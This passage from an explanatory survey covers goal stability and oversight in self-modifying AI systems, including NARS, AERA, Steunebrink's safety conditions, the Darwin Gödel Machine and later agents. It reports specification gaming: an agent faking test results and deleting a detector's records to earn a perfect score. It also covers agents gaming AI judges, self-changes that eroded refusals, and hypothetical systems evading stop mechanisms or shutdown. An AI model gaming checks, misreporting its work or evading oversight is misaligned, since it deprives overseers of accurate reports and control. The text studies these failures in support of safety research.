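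*Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) applies the argument to the fear that almost any advanced system will seek to protect itself and acquire resources. Wang agrees that such goals are very likely to arise. He recommends preventing them from becoming dominant, since people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs. This is sensible, but it requires something that recognizes a dangerous goal and restrains it. The 2020 design deliberately has no "supergoal", and even the measures of the system's overall state compete with its other goals on equal terms. That makes single-minded pursuit of one built-in goal less likely, but it also means that no goal is guaranteed priority over a harmful one.

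*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving a self-modifying system goals about its own goals. Some of these metagoals would keep the goal system stable, and others would let it change at a controlled pace. In NARS, metagoals expressed in Narsese would be open to revision too, unless the designers moved them into the fixed core.

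### Education instead of guarantees

If a system's goals depend on its experience, people can influence those goals through that experience. Wang defended this view in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety. Both agreed that AGI could be dangerous, but Muehlhauser wanted safety research to come before capabilities research. Wang replied that nobody could work out how to educate an AGI without knowing how to build one, and that researchers would learn how to educate one mostly by working with "baby AGIs". He compared the demand for a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

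Wang wrote that even education "cannot guarantee safety", because designers cannot fully control what a system experiences. A system with the right goals could still cause harm through ignorance in a new situation. One reader of the exchange objected that education often fails with children too, even though children have more predictable drives and physical limits.

Muehlhauser accepted that a system would change its instrumental goals, which it pursues as means, but he expected an advanced system to protect its final goals. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. This argument applies to agents that treat certain goals as final and can foresee the consequences of losing them. It applies poorly to NARS, which has no permanent boundary between final and derived goals. However, a NARS that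 reasoned about its own desires might still derive the goal of preserving one of them.

If Muehlhauser is right, teachers have to correct a bad goal before the system can defend it. If Wang is right, they have no such deadline, but later experience can undo good teaching as well as bad.

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) turn the idea into a rough plan. An AGI would start with little knowledge and few resources, so it would be relatively harmless at first. Its developers would monitor and confine it, teach it peaceful ways of achieving its goals, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. Bieger and colleagues think it should not be difficult to notice if a young system is rapidly improving itself or acquiring resources, which would give developers a chance to intervene early.

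The argument's weakest point is the claim that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never learned. NARS can combine harmless skills in new ways, which Hammer counts among the strengths of its rules. A robot that has learned to move boxes and to close doors already knows enough to block an exit. Its teachers would have to consider what it could do by combining lessons, as well as what each lesson teaches.

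Developers might at least be able to find out where a system's education went wrong. The 2020 report recommends running OpenNARS, the main open-source version of NARS, on a single thread at first, so that the same initial memory and the same recorded inputs always produce the same behavior. This is meant to make debugging easier, but developers could also replay a system's history to find when a harmful goal first appeared, then roll back to a memory saved before that point.

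### What the experiments cover

Hammer tested whether ONA can learn skills as well as Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Both systems received the same inputs, and the Q-learner received a reward of 1 whenever ONA's goal event occurred. Each system did 10 runs per task, with 10,000 steps in each run.

| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
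|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | Food items collected | 91 | 87 |

ONA and Q-learning differed most clearly in the first version of Pong, where a command to move left kept the bat moving until the player issued another command. The result of doing nothing therefore depended on an earlier action, which Q-learning's table did not record. ONA learned to use the stop action in seven of ten runs, and the Q-learner never did. When Hammer removed that action, the two systems performed almost equally well. In the grid task, Hammer writes that Q-learning was slightly ahead at the end, but his table of final scores favors ONA.

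These results show that a system that reasons from evidence can learn simple skills about as well as a basic form of reinforcement learning, but they don't show that it would match stronger methods. Hammer's settings for the Q-learner also gave future rewards very little weight, which may have put it at a disadvantage when food was several steps away.

More importantly for safety, each task had one unchanging goal. Hammer left multiple and changing goals to later work. None of the NARS papers discussed here reports a test of goal stability, meaning whether the system keeps serving the goals people gave it as it derives new ones. Wang's case that alienated goals remain manageable therefore rests on argument and analogies with people. A simple test would be to give NARS a goal, let it derive others, withdraw the original, and measure how long it keeps pursuing the derived ones.

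The developers' reports suggest another reason for caution. In 2020, Wang and colleagues described the language and logic of NARS as relatively stable, but the control mechanism, which determines what the system reasons about next, was still under development. They warned that the rules for building compound terms could cause a combinatorial explosion, which they relied on evidence and priorities to contain. They had not decided whether concepts linked to bad experiences should receive more attention or less. Hammer and Lofthouse's *'OpenNARS for Applications'*, also from 2020, describes their own version, in which they changed the control process and the handling of limited resources. Wang's *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (2025) still names the control mechanism as a focus of current work.

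Goal drift depends on this unfinished part because priorities determine which goals last. The education that Wang relies on for safety was also at an early stage. The 2020 report calls "education materials and procedures" crucial for controlling NARS and lists them under future work, along with ways to evaluate the system.

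## AERA: small revisable models under fixed drives

NARS can lower the priority of a goal that people gave it, or stop pursuing it. AERA's designers shared Wang's premise that the system has too little knowledge and too few resources. They let AERA revise almost everything it learns, but from the start they did not let it revise the part that manages its motivation.

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. "Autocatalytic" means that the system's own operation produces its components, "endogenous" means that its behavior comes from its own goals and processes, and "reflective" means that it can inspect a record of what it does. Nivel and colleagues developed AERA at Reykjavik University, IDSIA and several other institutions. They wanted it to control machinery such as robots, cars and power grids for long periods without help from its designers.

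### Growing a program from a seed

AERA follows a method called constructivist AI, which the project's *Frequently Asked Questions* page traces to a 2009 keynote paper by Kristinn Thórisson. Programmers write a small seed and a set of general mechanisms, and the system builds the rest from experience. In conventional software engineering, programmers design each part and decide how the parts work together.

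The seed contains the system's drives, a few initial models, and the basic things it can sense and do. Some drives describe a state the system cannot observe, such as "keep operating successfully", so the designers write top-level models by hand to link each drive to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. A fixed program called the executive runs the models, schedules the work, creates new models, and checks their predictions. Nivel and colleagues expect a deployed system to have thousands of models, almost all of them learned.

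Each model has two sides, a cause and an effect. For example, the cause might be that a hand holding a block moves to a certain spot, and the effect that the block is then at that spot. If AERA sees someone carry a block, it runs the model forward and predicts where the block will be. If AERA has the goal of getting a block to the spot, it runs the model backward and derives the sub-goal of moving its own hand there. Another model can represent a condition, here that the hand must first grab the block. The chain of sub-goals ends with a command the hardware can carry out. If there is time, AERA simulates a sub-goal before committing to it, to check whether it would make another goal fail.

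AERA learns when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. The executive looks through recent events, sets aside those that existing models already explain, and builds candidate models from the rest, treating earlier events as possible causes of later ones. If a robot presses a button, a phone rings and a light comes on just before a door opens, AERA may create three explanations for the door opening, at least two of which are probably wrong. The design therefore depends on how AERA rates the models afterwards.

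### How a model gains and loses influence

The executive rates each model by its reliability:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1).

The extra 1 lowers reliability most for models with little experience. A model whose only prediction was right has a reliability of 0.5, and one that has been right in all 99 of its predictions has 0.99. The formula gives the same number as multiplying frequency by confidence in NARS, with *k* set to 1.

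Nivel and colleagues give the example of a system that wants to take a bus to Reykjavik University. Its initial model is that any bus goes there, whatever its color, line number and license plate. It then observes four buses:

| Bus | Reached the university? |
|---|---|
| Yellow, line 19, plate SX445 | Yes |
| Yellow, line 19, plate KH203 | Yes |
| Yellow, line 14, plate PK238 | No |
| Yellow, line 15, plate UH714 | No |

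After the first bus, the system adds a condition for success that covers only that exact bus. The second bus differs only in its plate, so the system adds a more general condition that covers any yellow bus on line 19, whatever its plate. The general condition has two successes in two trials, so its reliability is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

The two failures have only the color in common, so the system derives a general condition for failure that covers a yellow bus on any line with any plate. Two of the four buses support this condition, so its reliability is 2/(4 + 1) = 2/5. The system also recalculates the reliability of the condition for line 19, which now has two successes in four trials, and it falls from 2/3 to 2/5. This drop is odd because neither failed bus was on line 19. If the calculation had counted only the buses that the condition covers, the reliability would have stayed at 2/3.

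To decide whether to use a model, the executive compares its most likely condition for success with its most likely condition for failure. At the next line 19 bus, the two general conditions would tie at 2/5. The system avoids the tie by adding an exception that stops the failure condition from applying to line 19. If further trips show that license plates don't matter, the conditions for particular plates will do worse than the general ones, and the executive will eventually delete them.

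Models lose their influence in two stages. Suppose the designers set the threshold for deactivation at 0.5 and the threshold for deletion at 0.2, and a model has been right in 6 of 9 trials, for a reliability of 6/(9+1), or 0.6. After four more failures, its reliability is 6/14, or about 0.43, and the executive deactivates it. The model keeps making predictions, which the executive checks, but no active model can use them. Three correct predictions in a row would raise its reliability to 9/17, or about 0.53, and reactivate it. If it instead fails 17 more times, its reliability drops below 0.2 and the executive deletes it.

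A long record of success would make this process very slow. A model with 1,000 correct predictions and no errors would need 1,000 failures in a row to fall below 0.5, even if the world had changed. The executive therefore bases these decisions on a temporary rating that treats a long record as a fixed, smaller number of trials. A separate routine can delete the models that have gone unused the longest.

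### What the drives hold in place

Nivel and colleagues do not let AERA rewrite how it manages its motivation, because such changes might let it escape its designers' constraints. But protecting a drive does not guarantee that the system will pursue what its designers meant by it. In AERA's main experiments, one drive was to please an interviewer, and the top-level model counted the drive as satisfied when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question. People also say "thank you" to end a conversation they dislike. A system could satisfy this drive without pleasing anyone, and the protection would keep the faulty definition in place.

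The protection also has gaps. If AERA runs short of computing power, the design allows it, or a second AERA system supervising it, to lower the priority of some drives. Since a drive can express a constraint, an overloaded system might neglect a safety rule even though the rule's wording stays the same. Models can also issue commands that change some of the thresholds that filter out unreliable information, so the system can alter part of its own evaluator. The team's experiments did not use these self-control functions.

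When two goals conflict, AERA favors the one with the higher expected value, which depends on urgency and likelihood of success but not directly on how much harm a failure would do. The urgency of a goal is

urgency = 1 − (time left) / (longest time left for anything in the system + *U*),

where *U* is a small positive constant. Suppose a robot has 10 seconds to deliver a parcel, and in 100 seconds it will need enough charge to reach a charging station. With *U* = 1, the delivery has an urgency of about 0.90 and the charging goal about 0.01. If their likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.9, their expected values are about 0.54 and 0.009. The robot would deliver the parcel even if it predicted that this would leave it stranded. Designers could reduce the problem by giving constraints short deadlines and renewing them often, since AERA already renews its drives regularly.

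An operator would have trouble correcting such a decision. Nivel and colleagues define an endogenous system as one that no operator can control directly. It takes only indirect instructions and, like a person, judges them by what it knows at the time. Eurisko's users were in a similar position, since they could only make requests. This arrangement makes sense for a machine that has to work far from its designers, but it requires the drives to be right. The system cannot change a wrong drive, and the operator can only give instructions that the system will judge partly by that drive. A separate power switch would still work, at least until the system learned to predict what happens when someone uses it.

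### Whether small changes need a shield

Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA, unlike the Gödel machine, "doesn't need shielding against destructive rewriting" because it never replaces large parts of itself at once. It can always add a model, because a new model will probably have lower reliability than established ones and so will have little effect until evidence accumulates. It can also always remove a model, because by then it has seen that model cause bad results and will immediately replace it with several better candidates.

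The argument about additions relies on new models having to gain influence by predicting correctly, but a few correct predictions can be enough. An established model that has been right in 80 of 100 trials has a reliability of 80/101, or about 0.79. A new model that is right four times in a row has 4/5, or 0.80. If a useless model's predictions come true half the time by chance, it has a 1 in 16 chance of such a run, so about six of 100 useless models would overtake the established one in their first four trials. Further trials would expose most of them, but until then they could influence what the system does.

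A small change can also have a large effect if it links skills the system already has. Suppose a robot can drape a cloth over things, and it stops moving whenever its camera detects a person. If it then learns one new model, that a covered camera detects nobody, it has a way to keep moving when it is in a hurry. The rating system would not remove this model, even though it is dangerous, because reliability measures accuracy and the model's predictions are correct. Only a drive could prevent the harm here, and only if it concerned the people themselves and not the camera's output.

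AERA can also delete a model that has not produced bad results. The routine that removes unused models could delete one that predicts what happens when a cooling pump fails, because the pump has not failed for years. When the executive deletes a model for making mistakes, those mistakes have already happened. Simulating a sub-goal beforehand may prevent some of them, but the simulation uses the same models.

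Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that the system's rewrites would be useless if the environment were too deceptive or adversarial. They could even be harmful, because someone who controlled what the system observed could give a false model a long record of success and then exploit it.

The claim holds best against accidents like those in which Eurisko damaged the Lisp system it ran on. A learned model in AERA cannot overwrite the executive, however badly it performs, because the designers put the executive and the drives in a fixed core. Small changes make errors easier to find and remove, but they could not replace the protection this core provides.

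### Learning to conduct an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested AERA with an agent called S1, which watched two people talk and then took the place of either one. The people saw each other as animated figures in a virtual room, with a table of objects between them. Motion sensors and microphones recorded their movements and speech, and S1 received the data in real time.

| | Moving blocks | Discussing recycling |
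|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's task | Get the other person to move cubes and spheres | Ask about the materials of six objects and how to recycle them |
| Language | A small set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Errors reported afterwards | None | None |

The seed for the first experiment included commands to move a hand, grab, release and point, along with models of what these commands do. S1 learned to connect the word "there" with a pointing gesture and to work out which object "it" referred to. S1 also learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it. In the second experiment, S1 learned to form sentences, take turns, and give answers that matched the questions.

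The most interesting result for safety involved a time limit. S1 had seen the interviewer interrupt when time was running out. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately took unusually long to answer the first questions, a delay S1 had never seen. S1 predicted that the interview would run over and its goals would fail, so it interrupted. It had applied a constraint to a new situation, but this constraint helped it reach its goals. The experiments did not test whether S1 would obey one that made its goals harder to achieve.

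The absence of errors is impressive but rests on limited evidence. S1 observed two of its developers, and in the recycling experiment it was then tested with one of them. The speech recognizer made so many mistakes that the developers restricted its output to the 100 permitted words. They looked for errors by inspecting videos and used a statistical method to compare the timing and order of events with those in the human conversations. The recordings of S1 lasted tens of minutes. If they included 200 turns, for example, a true error rate of 1.5% would still produce no errors about 5% of the time.

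S1 also didn't use AERA's ability to model and adjust its own operation, although the developers had implemented it. The experiments show that a system can learn a complicated skill by adding and removing small models under fixed drives, but they provide no evidence about whether the drives would hold if the system could also change its own thresholds and priorities.

### AERA since 2024

The project's *Welcome to AERA* page describes the system as still under development. The page also calls AERA the only implemented system that achieves bounded recursive self-improvement, but the success-story learner seems to qualify too, since it improved its own learning within fixed limits in 1997.

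*Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) proposes a new way for AERA to choose plans. The system treats a plan as an argument, searches its models for attacks, meaning anything that could defeat the plan, and then looks for a way to counter each one. In the paper's example, an agent is walking to a water hole when it notices a dark shape that might be a snake. A snake would defeat the plan, so the agent throws a stone to see whether the shape moves. Someone who asked why it threw the stone could get an answer from the graph of attacks and counterattacks.

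This could make AERA's decisions easier to check than a list of reliability scores would, but the system can only consider attacks it can predict from its models. Eberding and colleagues also expect the system to use some higher-level goal to work out how important each goal is, without further information from its developers. An operator could then read why the system had ranked a safety goal low, but might not be able to change the ranking.

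They also write that AERA "currently doesn't handle multiple conflicting goals". The 2013 design contained rules for such conflicts, and a drive that expresses a constraint depends on those rules to block a harmful sub-goal. The table of functions published with the open-source code, OpenAERA, is consistent with this limitation. The functions listed as demonstrated include rating models, reactivating them, and remembering deleted models so as not to create them again. They do not include resolving conflicts between predictions or reactivating a learned condition for failure. A system that wrongly dropped such a condition might therefore be unable to restore it.

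Another extension would give AERA more ways to create models. The original design learned only from surprises. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) describe a mechanism that proposes new causal models for unfamiliar situations by analogy with familiar ones. This should help the system act sensibly before it has much experience, but it also means acting on models with little evidence behind them. Outside the project, *ActPC-Chem* (2024) compares its self-rewriting rules with AERA's models but avoids some of AERA's commitments about how rules work and learn, because they do not always fit its mathematics.

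### Five conditions for changing oneself

Bas Steunebrink, who had tried to implement the Gödel machine, came to see AERA as an example of a broader class that he called experience-based AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, recommended a grant of $196,650 for him to study how to keep such systems safe as they grow. In a talk at an AI safety workshop in January 2017, Steunebrink listed five conditions for a system's changes to itself. In AERA, they work roughly as follows:

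- *Fine-grained*: each change adds or removes one very small model.
- *Additive*: a new model joins the old ones without overwriting them.
- *Tentative*: a new model has little influence at first.
- *Rated over time*: the model's influence rises or falls with its record.
- *Revertible*: the system can deactivate or delete the model later.

Such a system can make a change without first proving anything about it. It tries the change and keeps or rejects it based on experience, much as the success-story algorithm does, but one small model at a time. It can also undo an old change without undoing the newer ones, which the success-story algorithm could not do.

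The list would be safer with a sixth condition, that a change must not be able to influence how the system rates it. Eurisko's H59 was a small addition to a large set of rules, it gained influence only as its score rose, and Lenat could delete it. It still went wrong, because it could falsify the record behind its own rating. AERA largely meets the sixth condition because its fixed executive checks the predictions, but the condition would have to be explicit for other designs.

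The five conditions concern how a system changes, and Steunebrink relied on education to instil its values. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* that Steunebrink and his colleagues were working out what to teach such a system, in what order, and how to test its understanding. Depending on the results, the teachers would continue, repeat a lesson or "go back to the drawing board". They would also put the system under pressure to see whether it still respected its constraints, a kind of test S1 never had. Steunebrink told Kumar that much work remained on these methods.

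Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, explain why protecting the drives is not enough. Even if the system cannot delete a drive, careful programming cannot rule out every way it might get around one, such as a robot operating on its own hardware. They propose testing whether a system understands and values its constraints. They also doubt the safety of systems that prove each change correct according to an initial utility function, because the function itself might be flawed. This objection is fair, but it also applies to AERA's drives, since a system that cannot delete a flawed drive will keep pursuing it. Education can help only if it changes how the system interprets the drive.

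### The dispute over verifiable safety

In the same talk, Steunebrink criticized a draft principle for AI design. Under the draft, humans should be the main designers of AI systems, and whenever a system creates or modifies algorithms, people must still be able to verify the safety of the "full new system". He called this approach to self-improvement "wrong and unsafe".

His objection came from his doubts about formal proof. The grant summary lists the same problems the Gödel machine faced: simplified assumptions about the world, Löb's theorem, and the long search for changes that are both useful and provable. A rule that required proof might therefore give people confidence in a guarantee that fails in a situation the designers had not imagined.

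The argument for the principle starts from the worry, also stated in the grant summary, that a highly intelligent machine may modify itself in ways that break its designers' constraints. If one such change could do irreversible damage, rating it afterwards would be too late. For example, a system that controls a power grid would have to cause a blackout to learn from experience which of its new models causes one.

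The draft's reference to the *full* new system also addresses a weakness of rating models one at a time, since two models may be safe separately but dangerous together, as with the robot's cloth and camera. But checking every combination is impractical. A system with 1,000 models has 499,500 pairs, and testing each pair for one minute would take almost a year, during which the system would learn many more models.

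This problem counts against the draft if "verifiable safety" means checking every consequence of every change. The requirement is much easier to defend if it covers a few specific properties, such as that no change can alter the drives or disable the stop command. Designers can check properties like these without predicting everything the system will learn, provided that the relevant code is in the fixed core. AERA already relies on one of these properties, so Steunebrink's example supports a narrow version of the principle he rejected.

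His slides also give a revised wording, under which systems whose self-improvement could lead to exponential growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This version no longer requires verification and doesn't specify the measures. It also might not apply to a slowly improving system that controls something dangerous. Steunebrink was still dissatisfied because neither version mentioned what he considered the central problem, getting an AI to understand how a chain of actions can lead to a violation of ethical constraints.

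Steunebrink then argued that a controller must be at least as powerful as what it controls, so an AI that becomes much more powerful than people can only be controlled by itself. This is too strong as a general rule, since a simple switch can stop a machine that outperforms its operator at everything else, and a small piece of protected code stopped H59. The argument is more convincing for the case he had in mind, a system that can persuade people not to use the switch or physically prevent them from using it. He concluded that such a system's values must become stable before it reaches that point, which he called the "deadline of control".

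To know how close the deadline is, teachers who follow this plan would have to measure how fast a system is improving and whether its grasp of the constraints is keeping up. Nine years after the talk, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen et al., 2026) still identifies measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the most neglected part of the field.

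## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

AERA learns its program from scratch, one small model at a time. More recent self-programming systems start with a language model that can already write software. The model can read an ordinary Python program and propose and make changes, so it can also edit the program that runs it.

An agent of this kind works in a loop. A program around the language model, called the scaffold or harness, sends it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model stops. People cannot read the weights of the model, which is a neural network, but they can inspect the scaffold's ordinary code line by line, as they could inspect Eurisko's rules.

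### What an agent can change

A coding agent could change itself in any of these ways:

| Part | Example of a self-made change |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Add an instruction to run the tests before finishing |
| Memory | Store a note on how it solved a similar task |
| Tools | Write a tool that replaces one line of a file |
| Control logic | Make three attempts and submit the best |
| Model weights | Train on tasks that it invented for itself |

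The first four are changes to the scaffold. Ren and colleagues describe them as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. A person can delete a bad instruction from a prompt and keep the rest. Because a retrained network has no separate instruction to delete, the usual remedy is to restore the old weights and lose whatever else the training achieved.

Chen notes that an agent's revised answer disappears when the task ends, whereas changes to its scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. A bad note in the agent's memory can therefore affect tasks long after the one that produced it.

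### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a deliberately simple coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. Each round had five steps:

1. *Choose.* A fixed routine picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
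2. *Diagnose.* Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a task it had failed. It then described one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software developer.
3. *Edit.* The parent made the change in its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. *Test.* The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the strongest agents went on to a larger set.
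5. *Keep.* The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favored agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent that solved a share *α* of its tasks and had *n* working offspring received the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four offspring gets 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This gave weak agents a chance to produce better descendants. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents, and a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

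In the main experiment, only 51% of the new agents could still edit code. The changes that broke the rest affected only those new versions, and their parents stayed in the archive. The fixed core consisted of the model's weights, the archive, the choice of parents, the diagnosis step and the tests.

### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench contains real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also tested versions of the system with one component removed.

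| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the next parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 more. The archive mattered more than self-editing, since without it the score rose by only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. However, unequal spending weakens the comparison, because a full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000. The paper reports repeated runs of the full system only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

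Some of the Polyglot gain was specific to the tasks used for selection. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both (14.2% on the full benchmark).

Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The agents enabled their editor to show part of a file and replace a single passage. They also learned to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. As a small check against weak work, one change made the agent try again if its patch was empty or altered only test files.

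Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other language models. The evidence is strong on SWE-bench, where, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The evidence is weak on Polyglot, where the agent that had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini beat the starting agent by little more than one point with two Claude models.

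### A perfect score from a missing record

The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits and limited network access, and could change only their own Python code. Zhang and colleagues monitored the scores and the changes, and the archive recorded every agent's ancestry, which made rollback possible. They report finding no harmful or malicious behavior, but in the notes published with the code they warn that code written by the models "may still behave destructively".

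They did find specification gaming. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call instead of calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by a company that helped develop the system, explains that the agent then took such false logs as real and went on as if its changes had passed.

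The researchers tried to make the system stop inventing tool use. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on whether it avoided doing so, and ran 150 rounds. One agent legitimately reached 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its ancestry, by removing the records that the detector relied on rather than solving the problem. It had been instructed to leave those records alone.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from the agents during self-editing, and saw more gaming when they left it visible. But the detector relied on records produced by code that the agents could edit, so hiding it did not protect its inputs. Eurisko's H59 exploited the same kind of gap when it falsified the list of discoverers. Sakana AI credits the change history with making the problem easy to detect. The perfect score probably also helped by giving people a reason to look, since a gamed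 score of 1.5 would have been less conspicuous.

The main experiments had a similar weakness. The diagnosis step could read the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so a proposal could have leaked the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### What the successors opened up

Later systems moved more of the process inside the part that an agent can change, or altered how the fixed part works.

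| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's code | The tests and a new rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents (2026) | The agent's code and its method of improving agents | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) | Agents, their method of improvement, and the AI judges that grade them | The scoring program and a set of reference judgments |
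| Dream-RSI (2026) | The strategy for exploring possible solutions | The coding agent |

Dream-RSI is the most restrained of these agents. It improves its strategies in simulations built from past searches, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). The Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025, a contemporary of the Darwin Gödel Machine, is at the other extreme and edits its entire Python codebase (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

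The Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses credit assignment. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform, so the system pools the agent's results with theirs. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 80, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 52 of 80. The pooled success rate is 32% for A and 60% for B, so the system is more likely to branch from B. As with the success-story algorithm, a useless change can share the credit for a good one made afterwards.

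*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) questions the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at improving itself. This should hold for coding, because improving a coding agent is itself a coding task, but not for a task such as writing poetry. A hyperagent therefore contains both the code that does the task and the code that proposes improvements, and it can edit both.

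The hyperagents were tested on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. Over five runs, their median accuracy rose from 0 to 71%. The starting score was 0 only because the first agent's answers were not in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. When the improvement method stayed fixed, the median remained at 0. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, which was not significantly worse, so the hyperagents removed the need for human adaptation but did not clearly outperform it.

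The agents had also given themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance. When the researchers moved such agents to a new task, grading mathematics, the agents produced better graders, while the original agent's median gain after 50 attempts was zero. This is evidence that a system can improve its ability to improve, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the process speeds itself up.

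### When the evaluator changes too

The most consequential step was letting the evaluator change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) argues that fixed tests eventually become too easy or open to gaming, and that some tasks, such as writing a paper, have no direct test. Its system therefore evolves AI judges alongside the agents. In each stage, one frozen judge grades every agent while rival judges compete on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. A rival takes over only if it does better on those examples than the current judge. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, because scores from two judges are not comparable.

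On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent produced by a search with a fixed evaluator. Here the benchmark's tests still checked the code, and the evolving judge only added a second assessment.

The results are harder to interpret where the judges had no such support. Four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four came from the same evolving system, and no human reviewer read the papers. On mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline that people had designed. But the agent earned full marks on fewer attempts (48% against 55%), and its lead in average grade disappeared when Iacob and colleagues removed their own grader from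 the panel.

They also found that a reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate.

The reference examples are the part of this design that stays fixed, and they limit how far a judge can drift. But they cannot show how a judge will handle outputs unlike any of the examples, and the agents are searching for whatever the current judge will accept. Rewarding new judges for rejecting outputs that the previous judge wrongly accepted helps, but only after an agent has found the weakness.

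### Self-changes that lowered safety

Coding benchmarks would not show whether a self-improving agent had become more willing to do harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes, which they call misevolution. They studied agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model).

The clearest results come from two experiments that gave agents harmful programming requests before and after they had changed themselves:

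| What changed | Model | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The first agent had only stored lessons from ordinary software repairs. The second had developed a workflow that looked harmless, in which it made three attempts and selected one. It tended to select more detailed answers, which is useful for an ordinary request but can mean selecting the most harmful answer to a harmful request.

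Training on self-generated data also reduced safety in every model that Shao and colleagues tested, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The models included 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They checked one system every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that its safety declined gradually. An agent that operated a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

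Memory could cause a more sudden change. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The agent had learned specification gaming from a single misleading rating. In 40 other cases, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. In more than 60% of these cases, several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the business. None of the models did so without the memories. These tests did not measure how often an agent would form a misleading memory by itself.

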